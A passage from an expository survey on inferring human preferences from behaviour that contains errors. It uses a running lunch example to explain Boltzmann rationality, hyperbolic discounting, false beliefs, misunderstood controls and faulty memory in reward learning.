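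LESS does not specify what counts as similar. Bobu and colleagues' learner measures similarity by features that a researcher chose beforehand, such as the distance to the laptop. For lunches, a muffin is close to a doughnut if the features are sugar and fat, but not if they include whether the person can smell the food from the street. LESS also does not address systematic errors, because a doughnut that the person buys every time they pass the shop remains their most frequent choice there however the learner counts the alternatives.

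### Fitting β

The formula applies to any behavior that a researcher can describe as a choice from a set. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats six kinds of feedback this way. Someone who rates a robot's performance chooses a number from a scale, and someone who corrects its movement chooses one of the possible changes. Preference training of language models uses the two-option version. Comparing two finished drives is much easier than demonstrating a perfect one, so a single β is unlikely to fit every kind of feedback. Yet Ghosal and colleagues found that most earlier work either left β at 1 or set it by rule of thumb.

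They instead fit β in a calibration phase, where they give a person a known reward to pursue and choose the β that makes the person's choices most probable. For example, a researcher could ask the person with the ten lunches to play a game in which salads score one point more than doughnuts. If the person picks salad nine times out of ten, β is ln 9, or about 2.2 per point. The gap of ln 4 / β from the real lunches is then about 0.63 points. This separates carefulness from strength of preference, provided the person is as careful at lunch as in the game. That assumption may not hold, because the game lacks temptations such as the smell of the doughnuts.

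Ghosal and colleagues tested the method on simulated people navigating small grids. When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted β gave much better results than β = 1 and did nearly as well as the true value. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward is among the best explanations of their choices at any β. If the person does make a mistake, the probability the learner assigns to that mistake under the true reward falls exponentially as β rises. For example, if someone values salad one unit more than a doughnut, the probability that they choose the doughnut is 0.27 at β = 1 and 0.007 at β = 5, so a learner using β = 5 would nearly rule out the true reward after seeing that choice once. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a lower β.

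This does not contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem that a wrong β only rescales the reward, because the theorem assumes a learner that knows the whole policy and can scale the reward freely. Ghosal and colleagues' learner received five pieces of feedback and had to choose from a fixed grid of 1,000 candidate rewards, so it could not compensate for a wrong β by rescaling.

They also simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β helped with people who gave too little weight to the future, whose behavior often resembled that of a noisier person with the same values. At an extreme level of shortsightedness, however, the Boltzmann model fitted the behavior well under every candidate reward, so the learner could not identify the true one. Fitting β did not help with people who overestimated the chances of good outcomes. When that optimism was strong, no reward in the sample made a Boltzmann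 model behave much like them. Even where fitting β helped, a learner given the actual bias often did much better.

In a study with seven people, slippery controls made demonstrations difficult while comparisons stayed easy. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request. In the simulations, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people were reliable and less informative when they were not, so a learner with the wrong β can request the less informative kind. Seven people are too few to show how large the benefit would be in general. Ghosal and colleagues say that how to obtain β in practice remains an open question, because their method requires people to adopt a reward that the researcher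 already knows.

One could also fit a separate β for each kind of situation, assuming that people are less careful near a doughnut shop. Lowering β to zero on shop days makes salad and doughnuts equally likely there, whatever the person values. Two doughnuts in a row would then be unsurprising, but 73 in a row would still be extremely unlikely. β would have to be negative to make 73 likely for a person who values salad more. Ortega and Braun allow negative β and call such a person "anti-rational", because the person tends to choose the worst option. But reversing the sign of β and of every value leaves the formula unchanged, so this is Armstrong and Mindermann's negated pair again. A learner that allows negative β can explain the 73 doughnuts as a mistake, but it can no longer tell from the person's choices whether they want the doughnuts or want to avoid them.

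## Errors written into the model: inconsistency over time

A person might value salad more than doughnuts and still buy a doughnut every time they pass the shop, because a reward is more attractive when it is close. A Boltzmann learner would treat those purchases as evidence of what the person values. An explicit error model can account for the effect of closeness by changing the formula for how people discount future rewards.

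### Two ways to discount

Discounting means multiplying a reward by a weight that falls as the delay grows. In exponential discounting, the weight for a delay of t steps is γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, so each extra step of delay removes the same fraction of the value. In hyperbolic discounting, the discounted value is

value / (1 + k × delay)

where k sets how steeply the person discounts. At k = 1, the first step of delay halves a reward's value, but going from three steps to four removes only a fifth of what is left.

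Suppose the person with the ten lunches has k = 1. A doughnut is worth 6 to them as they eat it. A salad is worth 10, but its benefit comes one step later, when they feel well in the afternoon.

| When the person compares | Doughnut | Salad |
|---|---|---|
| At the shop | 6/1 = 6 | 10/2 = 5 |
| One step earlier | 6/2 = 3 | 10/3 = 3.33 |
| Three steps earlier | 6/4 = 1.5 | 10/5 = 2 |

The person prefers the salad on the way to lunch but the doughnut at the shop, which is a preference reversal. An exponential discounter can't have one here, because at every distance the salad is worth 10γ/6 times as much as the doughnut. They always prefer the salad if γ is above 0.6 and always prefer the doughnut if it is below. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) cites a proof that exponential discounting is the only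 form that never produces reversals, and decades of experiments in which people and other animals discount hyperbolically.

Many of those experiments use money. Someone might take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting* notes that many studies find this pattern for financial rewards, but that researchers have questioned whether choices about money measure time preference at all. People can receive money on one day and enjoy spending it on another, so their preferences about payment dates may not reflect when they want to enjoy things. This is less of a problem with choices about lunch.

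Economists often use a simpler formula, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies every delayed reward by the same extra constant below 1. If that constant is 0.5 and there is no other discounting, the person prefers the doughnut at the shop, by 6 to 5, and the salad at any earlier time, by 5 to 3. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes the usual analysis, which treats such a person as a series of players in a game, one for each period. Each player cares most about their own period and has to guess what the later players will do.

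### Naive and sophisticated agents

Agents with the same discount formula can differ in whether they foresee the reversal. A *naive* agent expects to keep their present preferences and is surprised at the shop. A *sophisticated* agent predicts the reversal and plans around it.

Suppose that, three steps from lunch, the person can reach the salad bar either by walking past the shop or by taking a quiet street that adds one step. A naive person expects to eat salad either way. The salad is now worth 2 to them by the short route and 10/6, or 1.67, by the quiet street, so they take the short route and end up with a doughnut. A sophisticated person knows that the short route ends in a doughnut, currently worth 1.5 to them, and takes the quiet street. If the quiet street added two steps, however, the salad would be worth only 10/7, or 1.43, and the sophisticated person would walk to the shop knowing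 they would buy a doughnut, so their behavior would look the same as the naive person's.

Skalse and Abate add a *resolute* agent, which makes the best plan at the start and sticks to it even after its preferences change. In their example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and enjoying the results a step after that has a reward of 30. With k = 1, the whole sequence is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it looks worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is less than the 0 from going home.

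| Agent | What they do | Total without discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Joins and exercises | 13 |
| Naive | Joins, then goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Never joins | 0 |

All three have the same rewards and the same k. A learner that knew both would still need to know how the person anticipates their own behavior. A learner that didn't know this might take a sophisticated person's refusal to join as a sign that they don't care about fitness.

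### The model of Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman

Evans and colleagues built naive and sophisticated agents into a model of planning and then ran it backwards. The model keeps the Boltzmann formula for choices and adds a delay d, which is how far in the future the person imagines taking an action. With β for the rationality parameter, the probability of action a in situation s is

P(a | s, d) ∝ exp(β EU(s, a, d))

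and the expected utility in it is

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + k d) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

The first term is the utility of the action itself, discounted hyperbolically. The second is the average value of everything that follows, where s′ is the next situation and a′ is what the person expects to do there. The formula is recursive, so the person works through the plan one step at a time, adding 1 to the delay each time.

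Naive and sophisticated agents differ only in how they predict their future choice a′. A naive agent uses P(a′ | s′, d + 1), so it assumes it will evaluate the options then as it does now, from a distance. A sophisticated agent uses P(a′ | s′, 0), so it predicts the choice it will make when the time comes. Whenever either agent acts, d is 0, so only the sophisticated agent's predictions are right.

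In the lunch example, a naive person three steps away imagines reaching the shop with d = 3, values the doughnut at 1.5 and the salad at 2, and predicts they will choose the salad. A sophisticated person imagines the same moment with d = 0, values the doughnut at 6 and the salad at 5, and predicts they will choose the doughnut. The sophisticated person then uses d = 3 to calculate the doughnut's present value, 1.5.

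To infer values, the learner treats each combination of utilities, k, β and agent type as a possible explanation. The agent may be naive, sophisticated or non-discounting, and may also hold false beliefs. Evans and colleagues gave every quantity a uniform prior over a limited range and divided the ranges into a grid. They computed the probability of the observed path at each grid point, then used Bayes' rule to get the probability of each explanation.

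Their scenarios use a small map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. Each restaurant gives one utility on arrival and a second utility one step later, like the salad in the lunch example. Alice sets out on the shortest path to the cafe, but goes into the farther doughnut branch when she passes it. A consistent planner who wanted doughnuts would have gone to the nearer branch, and one who wanted the cafe would have kept walking. From this one path, the model infers that Alice either chooses very noisily or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the doughnuts, or she would not have headed for it, but not so much more that she could have resisted the doughnuts.

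A version of Alice's trip with the lunch numbers shows how narrow this range can be. Suppose the person, three steps from lunch, passes up the road to one doughnut shop and heads for the salad bar, but gives in at a second doughnut shop next door to the salad bar. A doughnut is worth 6, and there is no noise. The person sets out for salad only if its value S satisfies S/(1 + 4k) > 6/(1 + 3k), and gives in only if S/(1 + k) < 6.

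| k | Values of salad that fit the trip |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.25 | 6.9 to 7.5 |
| 1 | 7.5 to 12 |
| 3 | 7.8 to 24 |

Someone who discounts more steeply could value salad much more and still give in, so the trip alone doesn't show whether the person's preference and bias are both strong or both weak. But every value in the table is above 6, so if the person discounts naively, the trip shows that they value salad more than the doughnut they ate.

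The record of ten lunches is less informative, because it shows what the person ate but not whether they changed direction on the way. If k = 1 and getting a doughnut would take a two-step detour on ordinary days, then the eight salads require S/2 > 6/3 and the two doughnuts require S/2 < 6, so salad could be worth anything between 4 and 12. The record therefore fits both a person who gives in to temptation and an impatient person who likes doughnuts more than salad.

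Beth, the other character, takes a long detour to the cafe, avoiding the tempting branch. In the lunch example, if a sophisticated person with k = 1 takes a detour that adds one step, the salad must be worth between 9 and 12 to them. Below 9 the detour isn't worth it, and above 12 the person could walk past the shop without giving in. Similar conditions apply in Evans and colleagues' model, where the cafe's utility has to be high enough to justify a detour and the discounting steep enough to make one necessary.

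A model without time inconsistency can explain these paths only as noise. Another of Evans and colleagues' examples, about procrastination, shows the difference. Someone promises to comment on a friend's paper, which is due in eight days, and never does it. Doing the work has a utility of −1 that day and brings a benefit R on each remaining day, and each day the promise is outstanding has a tiny negative utility. A consistent planner would either do the work without delay or never promise. With k = 1, though, postponing the work by a day halves its felt unpleasantness, a gain of ½, and gives up one day's benefit, which feels like R/2. A naive person therefore postpones whenever R is below 1. At R = 0.5, they would put the work off every day, even though six days of benefit would add up to 3, three times the unpleasantness of the work.

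Given a week of this behavior, a model that allowed for discounting and one that didn't both inferred that the person put a low value on helping. The estimate was higher with discounting, because impatience could account for part of the delay. The model without discounting also had to infer a lot of noise, because it could not otherwise explain why someone would promise and then do nothing.

### What human judges inferred

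Evans and colleagues tested their model against people's judgments, assuming that people are good at judging each other's preferences in simple, familiar situations. In their first experiment, 120 participants in two groups saw either Alice's path or Beth's. Participants had already seen the same character make two trips that suggested a preference for the cafe, and they knew that the character had accurate information. They then rated four explanations from 1 to 3. The options for Alice were that the doughnuts tempted her, that she wanted variety, that she preferred doughnuts or that the cafe was too far away. For Beth they included avoiding temptation and enjoying a long walk. On average, participants rated temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth.

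That experiment gave participants a lot of help. The earlier trips established the preference for the cafe, the instructions ruled out ignorance, and temptation was already on the list. The experiment shows that people find temptation a plausible explanation, but not that they would have thought of it on their own.

The second experiment gave participants much less information. Another 31 people saw Alice's path and 40 saw Beth's, with no earlier trips and no assurance that the character was well informed, and they explained the behavior in their own words. Evans and colleagues sorted the answers into temptation, false belief, preference and "other". One participant suggested that the character hadn't known about a closer doughnut store. False beliefs and plain preferences scored higher than temptation. In the model, this is because temptation produces these paths only for a narrow range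 of utilities, as in the table above, while the other explanations are less restrictive. The model and the participants agreed on the three highest-scoring explanations, but this is a weak test because there were only four categories and one was "other".

The third experiment had three trips, including Beth's detour to the cafe. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the cafe. This rose when Evans and colleagues lowered the prior probability of high noise, because noise was the main competing explanation for the detour. The model without inconsistency could explain the detour only as noise, so it could predict little about future trips.

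Evans and colleagues report that 54 percent of participants chose the cafe, with a margin of seven points, but the margin may be wider. If each of the 50 participants gave a single answer, the usual formula gives a margin of about 14 points, or a range of 40 to 68 percent. The closeness of 54 and 59 does not strongly support the model, because 54 is a share of people and 59 is a degree of confidence.

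Even a perfect match with human judgments would show only that the assumptions about temptation built into the model are the same as the judges' own. Evans and colleagues' priorities for later work include finding a standard other than human judgment and using more realistic settings.

### How far behavior identifies the reward

Evans and colleagues' learner had to infer k and the agent type from a few trips. Skalse and Abate find that even a learner that already knew the person's discounting, β, type and entire policy could not always infer what the person would choose if they discounted differently.

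A person who chooses by the Boltzmann formula responds only to differences in value, so adding the same amount to every option in a situation does not change their choices. Skalse and Abate prove that, for naive and sophisticated discounters, two reward functions produce the same policy exactly when, in each situation, switching from one to the other shifts the value of every action by the same amount. The resulting ambiguity about reward is harmless with exponential discounting if the learner uses the person's own γ, because the shifts do not affect which policy is best. With hyperbolic discounting, a change in reward that does not affect the person's choices can matter a lot to someone who discounts exponentially or not at all.

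Suppose the walk to lunch begins at a fork, where one road leads to a doughnut and the other to a salad. Lunch is three steps away, so the person with k = 1 compares 1.5 with 2 and turns toward the salad. Now change the reward function by adding 5 for turning onto the salad road and subtracting 10 for the next step along it. At the fork, the person values this change at 5 − 10/2 = 0. One step later the loss of 10 is unavoidable, so it can't affect any choice. The person therefore behaves identically under both reward functions, at every β. But without discounting, the salad road is worth 10 under the original rewards and 10 + 5 − 10 = 5 under the changed ones, while the doughnut is worth 6 under both. A helper designed to follow the preferences the person would have if they were patient would send them down one road or the other, depending on which reward function it happened to learn.

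Skalse and Abate prove that such a pair exists for every true reward function in nearly every environment, if the task ends within a fixed number of steps and the person's weight on a reward one step away differs from the γ the learner wants to use. More data would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the learner knows the person's whole policy.

How damaging this is depends on which reward functions the learner considers. The changed reward function above describes a person who enjoys turning a corner and dislikes the next stride twice as much, and few researchers would take it seriously. If only meals have value, choices made at different distances are enough to determine those values. Let S be the value of the salad and D the value of the doughnut. In the example, the salad's discounted value is 1 lower than the doughnut's at the shop and 0.5 higher three steps earlier, so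 S/2 − D = −1 and S/5 − D/4 = 0.5. The only solution is S = 10 and D = 6. Evans and colleagues got informative answers partly because they attached utilities to restaurants. That restriction is reasonable for lunch but harder to justify for something like a career, where people may value the steps along the way as well as the outcome.

### The plan or the choice

Even a learner that had established all of this, including S = 10, D = 6 and k = 1, would still have to decide whether to serve the preference for salad that the person has on the way to the shop or the preference for a doughnut that they have once there. Evans and colleagues define the person's preferences as the undiscounted utilities, which makes the salad better by definition. Someone else could use the same equations, make identical predictions, and say that the person values whatever they choose at the moment of choosing. Skalse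 and Abate write that when preferences are inconsistent, there is no unambiguous sense in which one policy is better than another.

Using undiscounted utilities favours plans made long in advance. At a distance of t steps, the person compares 6/(1 + t) with 10/(2 + t), and as t grows, the ratio between them approaches 6 to 10. A learner that follows the person's plan without going to this limit needs a rule for which plan to follow. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, also with k = 1, a person can take 2 now or 3 one step later. If they start planning there, they choose the 2, because 2 is greater than 3/2, but if they started two steps earlier, they choose the 3, because 3/4 is greater than 2/3. A resolute person would therefore act differently in the same place depending on when they started planning.

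The best argument for the plan is that people often make sacrifices to keep to it. They take the quiet street, throw out the biscuits or pay a deposit they will lose if they give in. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) notes that people with self-control problems tend to recognize that their behavior conflicts with their long-term goals, and usually want to stop it. One argument against the plan is that the person at the shop is the one who gets to eat the lunch, while a planner can be strict without giving anything up. A plan may also reflect a flattering self-image, as a Netflix watch list can. When economists model the choice as a game between a person's selves at different times, none of those selves has a special claim to be the real person.

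The cause of the reversal also matters, and steep discounting is only one possibility. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) shows that randomly varying patience can produce reversals too. For example, suppose the person gives the next step's rewards a weight of 0.4 on some days and 0.9 on others, equally often. At the shop, salad is worth either 4 or 9 against the doughnut's 6, so they buy a doughnut half the time. Planning ahead, they expect an average weight of 0.65, so they prefer salad by 6.5 to 6. Under this account, they would buy doughnuts on both of two shop days a quarter of the time, so the ten lunches cannot rule it out. A year of lunches could rule it out if the person bought a doughnut on all 73 shop days.

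A perfectly patient person's choices can even follow the hyperbolic formula. Suppose they have to imagine how much they will enjoy each lunch, and the variance of the noise in their guesses grows in proportion to the delay. If they expect an average lunch to be worth 0, then by Bayes' rule they should multiply each guess by 1/(1 + k × delay), where k is the noise variance added per step of delay divided by the variance in how good lunches are. On average they will favor the salad from a distance and the doughnut at the shop, with no lapse of will. They choose this way because they can't clearly imagine how they will feel in the afternoon, so an assistant could help by reminding them how they felt after earlier salads.

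*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* describes a standard test for temptation, which is to move both options into the future so that neither offers immediate gratification. For instance, the person could order lunch the evening before. If they still ordered doughnuts on shop days, temptation would be a poor explanation. If they switched to salad, temptation would be a better explanation, but the patient person with noisy guesses would switch too. Taking a longer route to avoid the shop would be stronger evidence of temptation. A sophisticated discounter would give up some time to stay away, but the patient person has no reason to, because they expect to judge the lunches better once they are there.

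*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which considers AI systems that must act in a person's interest, acknowledges that inconsistency over time hinders attempts to learn a "true" objective. It suggests that correcting such inconsistencies may be a useful role for an adviser. An adviser who steers someone away from the shop sides with the plan, which is easier to defend if the person has already gone out of their way to avoid the shop. The record of ten lunches takes the route as given, so we can't tell from it whether the person chose a route to avoid the shop on any of the eight salad days.

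## Errors written into the model: false beliefs and faulty memory

Alice skipped the nearer doughnut branch and gave in at the farther one, so she seemed to value the vegetarian cafe more than doughnuts. That inference assumed she knew the nearer branch was open. If she didn't, the farther branch was the closest one she knew about, and her trip suggests that she likes doughnuts best.

It is easier to decide how to help someone who has a false belief than someone who gives in to temptation. With temptation, someone has to choose between the person's plan and their choice at the shop, but hardly anyone wants a helper to preserve their mistake about opening hours. When a false belief is involved, finding out what the person believed is harder than deciding how to help.

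### A walk to a closed restaurant

The model of Evans and colleagues includes people who don't know everything about their surroundings. Such a person starts with a probability p(s) for each possible state s of the world, such as "the noodle shop is open". When they observe something, o, they use Bayes' rule to revise each probability to p(s | o). They then choose by the Boltzmann formula, using the average value of each action over the states they consider possible. Leaving out discounting and later steps, this is

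P(a | o) ∝ exp(β Σ_s p(s | o) U(s, a))

The learner treats the person's initial beliefs as one more unknown and infers them together with the utilities.

Suppose lunch at the salad bar is worth 10 to someone who could walk straight there. They instead go by way of a noodle shop, an extra step that lowers the value of the trip by 1. They find the shop closed and continue to the salad bar. If they gave probability q to the shop being open, and noodles are worth N to them, the expected value of the longer route was qN + (1 − q) × 10 − 1. It was the better choice if q(N − 10) > 1.

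| Belief that the shop is open (q) | Noodles must be worth more than |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11.1 |
| 0.5 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 20 |
| 0 | No value is enough |

Someone who went to the noodle shop nearly sure it was open could slightly prefer noodles, while someone who doubted it was open must love them. Evans and colleagues found a related pattern when they closed the noodle shop on Beth's detour to the cafe. If Beth was confident that the shop was open, her path was most plausible when noodles had high utility. If she didn't think it was open, the utility of noodles made no difference, and the detour needed another explanation, such as avoiding temptation.

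The person may have an odd desire instead of a false belief. Perhaps they don't care for noodles but enjoy walking down that street. If a learner considers the two explanations equally plausible beforehand, and each predicts the longer route with probability 0.9, the learner will still consider them equally plausible after seeing the person take that route.

To tell the two explanations apart, an observer can watch what the person does after learning that the shop is closed, for example from a sign that says it will reopen next month. Someone who wanted noodles will now usually go straight to the salad bar, while someone who likes the street will usually keep taking the longer route. If each does so with probability 0.9, one direct walk favors the false-belief explanation by nine to one, and two favor it by 81 to one. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*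 (2025) compares explanations this way, adding the evidence from each new action to a running total.

The sign does not show how much the person likes noodles. To find that out, the learner could watch on days when the person can see that the shop is open, so that q is 1. If the person accepts detours with a penalty of up to 3 but no more, noodles are worth 13 to them. In that case, on the original walk they must have thought the chance that the shop was open was more than a third.

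This worked because the learner knew the person's beliefs on some days and could use them to infer the values. Known values can also be used to infer beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe research on professional tennis players, in which the researchers could reasonably assume that the reward was 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could infer from the direction of the serves how players thought each direction affected their chances of winning.

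Without such knowledge there are far too many unknowns. Rawat and Rust calculate that a policy with two actions in each of ten situations provides 10 numbers, while the discount factor, rewards and beliefs behind it involve 211. Economists often reduce the number of unknowns by assuming *rational expectations*, that is, that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. They can then estimate the beliefs from data about the world. However, this assumption rules out false beliefs, so an economist who used it would have to explain the walk to the closed shop in some other way.

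For the ten lunches, the corresponding test is a shop day when the person can see that the salad bar is open. If they still buy a doughnut, they aren't doing it because they think the salad bar is closed. They might believe that the doughnuts are healthier than they are, but testing that would take a different observation.

### Misunderstood controls

People can also be wrong about what their own actions do. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) considers users who control a machine badly because they misunderstand it. A user who presses "left" and crashes may have wanted to go somewhere sensible and expected the button to take them there.

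Their method uses a Boltzmann model with β fixed at 1, but it calculates the value of an action from what the user expects to happen:

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)], with s′ drawn from T(s′ | s, a)

Here T is the user's belief about how actions lead from one situation to the next, and V(s′) is the value of the next situation. Most earlier methods assumed T matched how the environment really works and inferred the reward R. Reddy and colleagues first give people tasks with a known R and find the T that makes their actions most probable. They then hold T fixed to infer what the same people want in new tasks.

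One known task is not enough to identify T, because if a user is trying to reach a particular square, their actions fit a T in which every button leads straight to that square. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's perfect optimizer, except that the belief, rather than the reward, is chosen to fit the behavior. Several tasks help because the same beliefs must explain attempts to reach different squares. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting T to results that some button could really produce, which assumes the user at worst confuses one button with another.

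They tested this on simulated users in a grid of 49 squares, with one task for reaching each square. The users had the four direction buttons mixed up. The method's estimates of their beliefs became more accurate with more tasks, and the beliefs were easier to learn when the mix-up was the same in every square than when it varied. Another simulated user ignored inertia and so kept overshooting the target. The method recovered this user's belief that the keys set speed directly, when they actually set acceleration.

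In the grid experiment, a standard method that assumed the users understood the buttons failed to learn their rewards, but it succeeded when Reddy and colleagues gave it the beliefs they had learned from tasks with known goals. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than their two-step approach. They connect this result to Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, and it is a good reason to collect some behavior for which the goal is known.

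Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Without help, they often crashed, playing as though gravity were weaker than it was. A slower version of the game's physics best explained their play. Reddy and colleagues used it to build an assistant that worked out where a player expected each keypress to take the craft, then fired the thruster that would come closest to that result in the real game. Each person played 45 rounds with the assistant and 45 without.

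With help, players had significantly more successful landings and significantly fewer crashes. They also took 84 actions a minute, up from 18. Their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

These results show that the learned physics was useful but are weaker evidence that players believed it. Someone who understood gravity but reacted slowly might also play as though the game were slower. A physics lesson would help a player with a false belief but not one with slow reactions. The assistant could help the slow player too, because it reduced the craft's average speed by 30 percent, and the study did not compare the assistant with simply slowing the game down. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, that people who know the real rules may plan with simpler ones because the real ones are too hard to compute.

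The method also assumes that the user's beliefs don't change, although players normally improve with practice. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study people who are still learning to act well. They prove that an observer can reliably infer these people's preferences in some cases and that no method can guarantee this in others.

### Faulty memory

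A person may have observed a fact and then forgotten it. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, give the example of someone searching for a misplaced phone in places that seem irrelevant to an onlooker. The search may be sensible given what the person remembers.

In one model of faulty memory, a person keeps a record of everything they have observed and done. At each step, every remembered sighting of an important object has a probability θ of being lost. The person then uses Bayes' rule to form beliefs from what is left, and chooses by the Boltzmann formula. They have to recompute their beliefs from the whole remaining record each time, because losing an old memory changes what they should conclude from the rest.

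Zhu and colleagues tested the model on simulated people in a T-shaped maze. Each person has to look into a room at the bottom to see an object, such as a ball, and then walk to the arm with the matching object. Those with perfect memory looked once and went to the correct arm. At θ = 0.4, they stayed to look several times. Repeated looks help because the memory of one look lasts three steps with a probability of 0.6³, or 0.22, while at least one of three such memories lasts with a probability of 0.52. At θ = 0.7, they sometimes forgot on the way and went back to check. At θ = 1, when looking was useless, they skipped the room and guessed.

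A learner that assumed perfect memory could easily conclude that the people who kept returning to the room liked being there. To estimate θ instead, Zhu and colleagues use a *nested particle filter*, which tracks many guesses at once. It starts with a set of candidate values for θ and, for each value, a set of simulated memories. After every action, the filter

1. applies forgetting to each simulated memory at the rate its θ specifies;
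2. works out what a person with that memory would believe, and how likely they would be to take the observed action;
3. gives more weight to the memories, and to the values of θ, that made the action likely.

Suppose someone looks at an object once and turns back three steps later, and that people turn back with probability 0.02 if they remember the object and 0.6 if they have forgotten it. The probability of turning back is then 0.02 at a forgetting rate of θ = 0, 0.47 at θ = 0.4 and 0.56 at θ = 0.6. Observing this one action nearly rules out perfect memory but barely distinguishes the other two rates. Zhu and colleagues found the same difficulty in a test where the true rate was 0.4. Their filter first narrowed the possibilities to around 0.4 and 0.6, and needed more observations to choose between them.

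Averaged over all the simulated people, the error in θ fell by 90 percent within 45 steps and was 0.0087 after 100. An assistant trained to use these estimates mostly left people with good memories alone, reminded moderately forgetful people of what they had seen, and told those with almost no memory which way to go.

These results show that the filter works when people forget exactly as the model specifies. Zhu and colleagues did not test it on real people, and they acknowledge that the model of forgetting is probably too simple for them. The filter was also given the people's goal, which was to reach the correct arm. If the learner had to infer that goal as well, either forgetfulness or a liking for the room could explain their behavior, just as either a false belief about the noodle shop or a liking for the street could explain behavior in the earlier example.

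### When uncertainty helps

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, prove that uncertainty can make values easier to identify, even though the learner must then infer beliefs as well.

In the noodle shop example, a person who always knows whether the shop is open goes on open days and stays away on closed days, whether noodles are worth 12 or 20 to them, so we can't tell the value from their choices. If they have to guess, their choices can distinguish the two values, because at 12 they go only when the chance of finding the shop open is above a half, and at 20 they go when it is above a tenth.

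Laidlaw and Russell study yes-or-no decisions of this kind, such as whether a doctor should treat a patient for a suspected heart attack. Let q be the probability that "yes" is right. They scale the losses so that a wrong "yes" has loss c and a wrong "no" has loss 1 − c. The expected loss of "yes" is then (1 − q)c and of "no" is q(1 − c), so the best rule is to say "yes" when q ≥ c. A learner can find c, which shows how the person weighs the two mistakes, from the probability at which the person's decisions switch.

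To estimate c to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of missing by more, it is enough to observe

m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

decisions, where p_c measures how common cases close to the switching point are. If q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p_c is 1, and 74 decisions give c to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. If close cases are ten times rarer, it takes 738. If the right answer is always obvious, no number of decisions is enough.

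The result extends to some systematic errors. A hurried doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the learner knows this, the same formula applies, with the probability based on only the information the doctor uses. If the learner doesn't know which information the doctor ignores, it may have to infer that too. This requires a further technical condition, and the number of decisions in Laidlaw and Russell's guarantee grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Assuming only that the doctor's decisions are nearly as good as possible is not enough, even with unlimited data.

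All of this requires that the person minimizes expected cost, which people often don't do, and that the decisions are separate from one another. Both the learner and the person must also know the real probabilities. Suppose noodles are worth 12 to someone who always overestimates the chance of finding the shop open by 0.2. They start going when the real chance is 0.3, and a learner that assumes they know the real chance infers that noodles are worth 13.3. Laidlaw and Russell's models of error allow a doctor to ignore evidence or weigh it badly, but assume the doctor still sets the best possible cutoff for the evidence they use.

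### When the learner is wrong about the world

A learner can identify a belief as false only if it has the facts to compare it with. In these experiments, the researchers supplied those facts. Evans and colleagues specified that the noodle shop was closed, Reddy and colleagues gave their program access to the real physics of the game, and Zhu and colleagues gave theirs the layout and rules of the maze.

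Suppose the noodle shop has reopened but the learner's map still lists it as closed. The person walks there because they know it is open. A learner that sees only their route attributes a false belief to them, and an assistant that acts on this will wrongly tell them the shop is closed. The test that separated the two explanations also gives the wrong answer here, because when the person keeps going after the assistant tells them this, the learner infers that they like the street.

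Smaller errors in the learner's knowledge also matter. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies learners that reconstruct beliefs using only an approximate model of the world. Errors in the model distort those beliefs and, through them, the inferred rewards. The paper derives an upper bound on how much this adds to the reward error.

A more careful learner would treat its map as uncertain and the person's behavior as evidence about the world. Suppose it assigns a 5 percent chance to the shop being open, and assumes that people walk there with probability 0.8 if it is open and 0.1 if it is closed. By Bayes' rule, one walk raises the chance that the shop is open to 30 percent, and a second raises it to 77 percent. These results depend heavily on the 0.8 and the 0.1, which describe how often people are right about opening hours. The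 learner can't estimate those numbers from this person's walks without separate information about when the shop was open.

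## Errors written into the model: limited planning

A chess player who sees the whole board, knows the rules and wants to win can still lose because they can't follow the consequences of each move far enough. This error involves no false beliefs about the position and no giving in to temptation. A learner that assumed good planning would have to treat the losing moves as noise or conclude that the player wanted to lose.

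Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2017), in the online textbook *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, call this kind of limit a cognitive bound, because any agent, human or machine, would run short of time or memory on a large enough problem. They reserve "cognitive bias" for errors on problems that are easy for a computer, such as keeping to a plan. They don't treat the distinction as firm, since many biases may be shortcuts that help people cope with their bounds.

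### Short-sighted or impatient

The simplest limit on planning is a limit on how far ahead a person looks. If r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, someone who looks C steps ahead, counting the present one, compares options by

r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{C−1}

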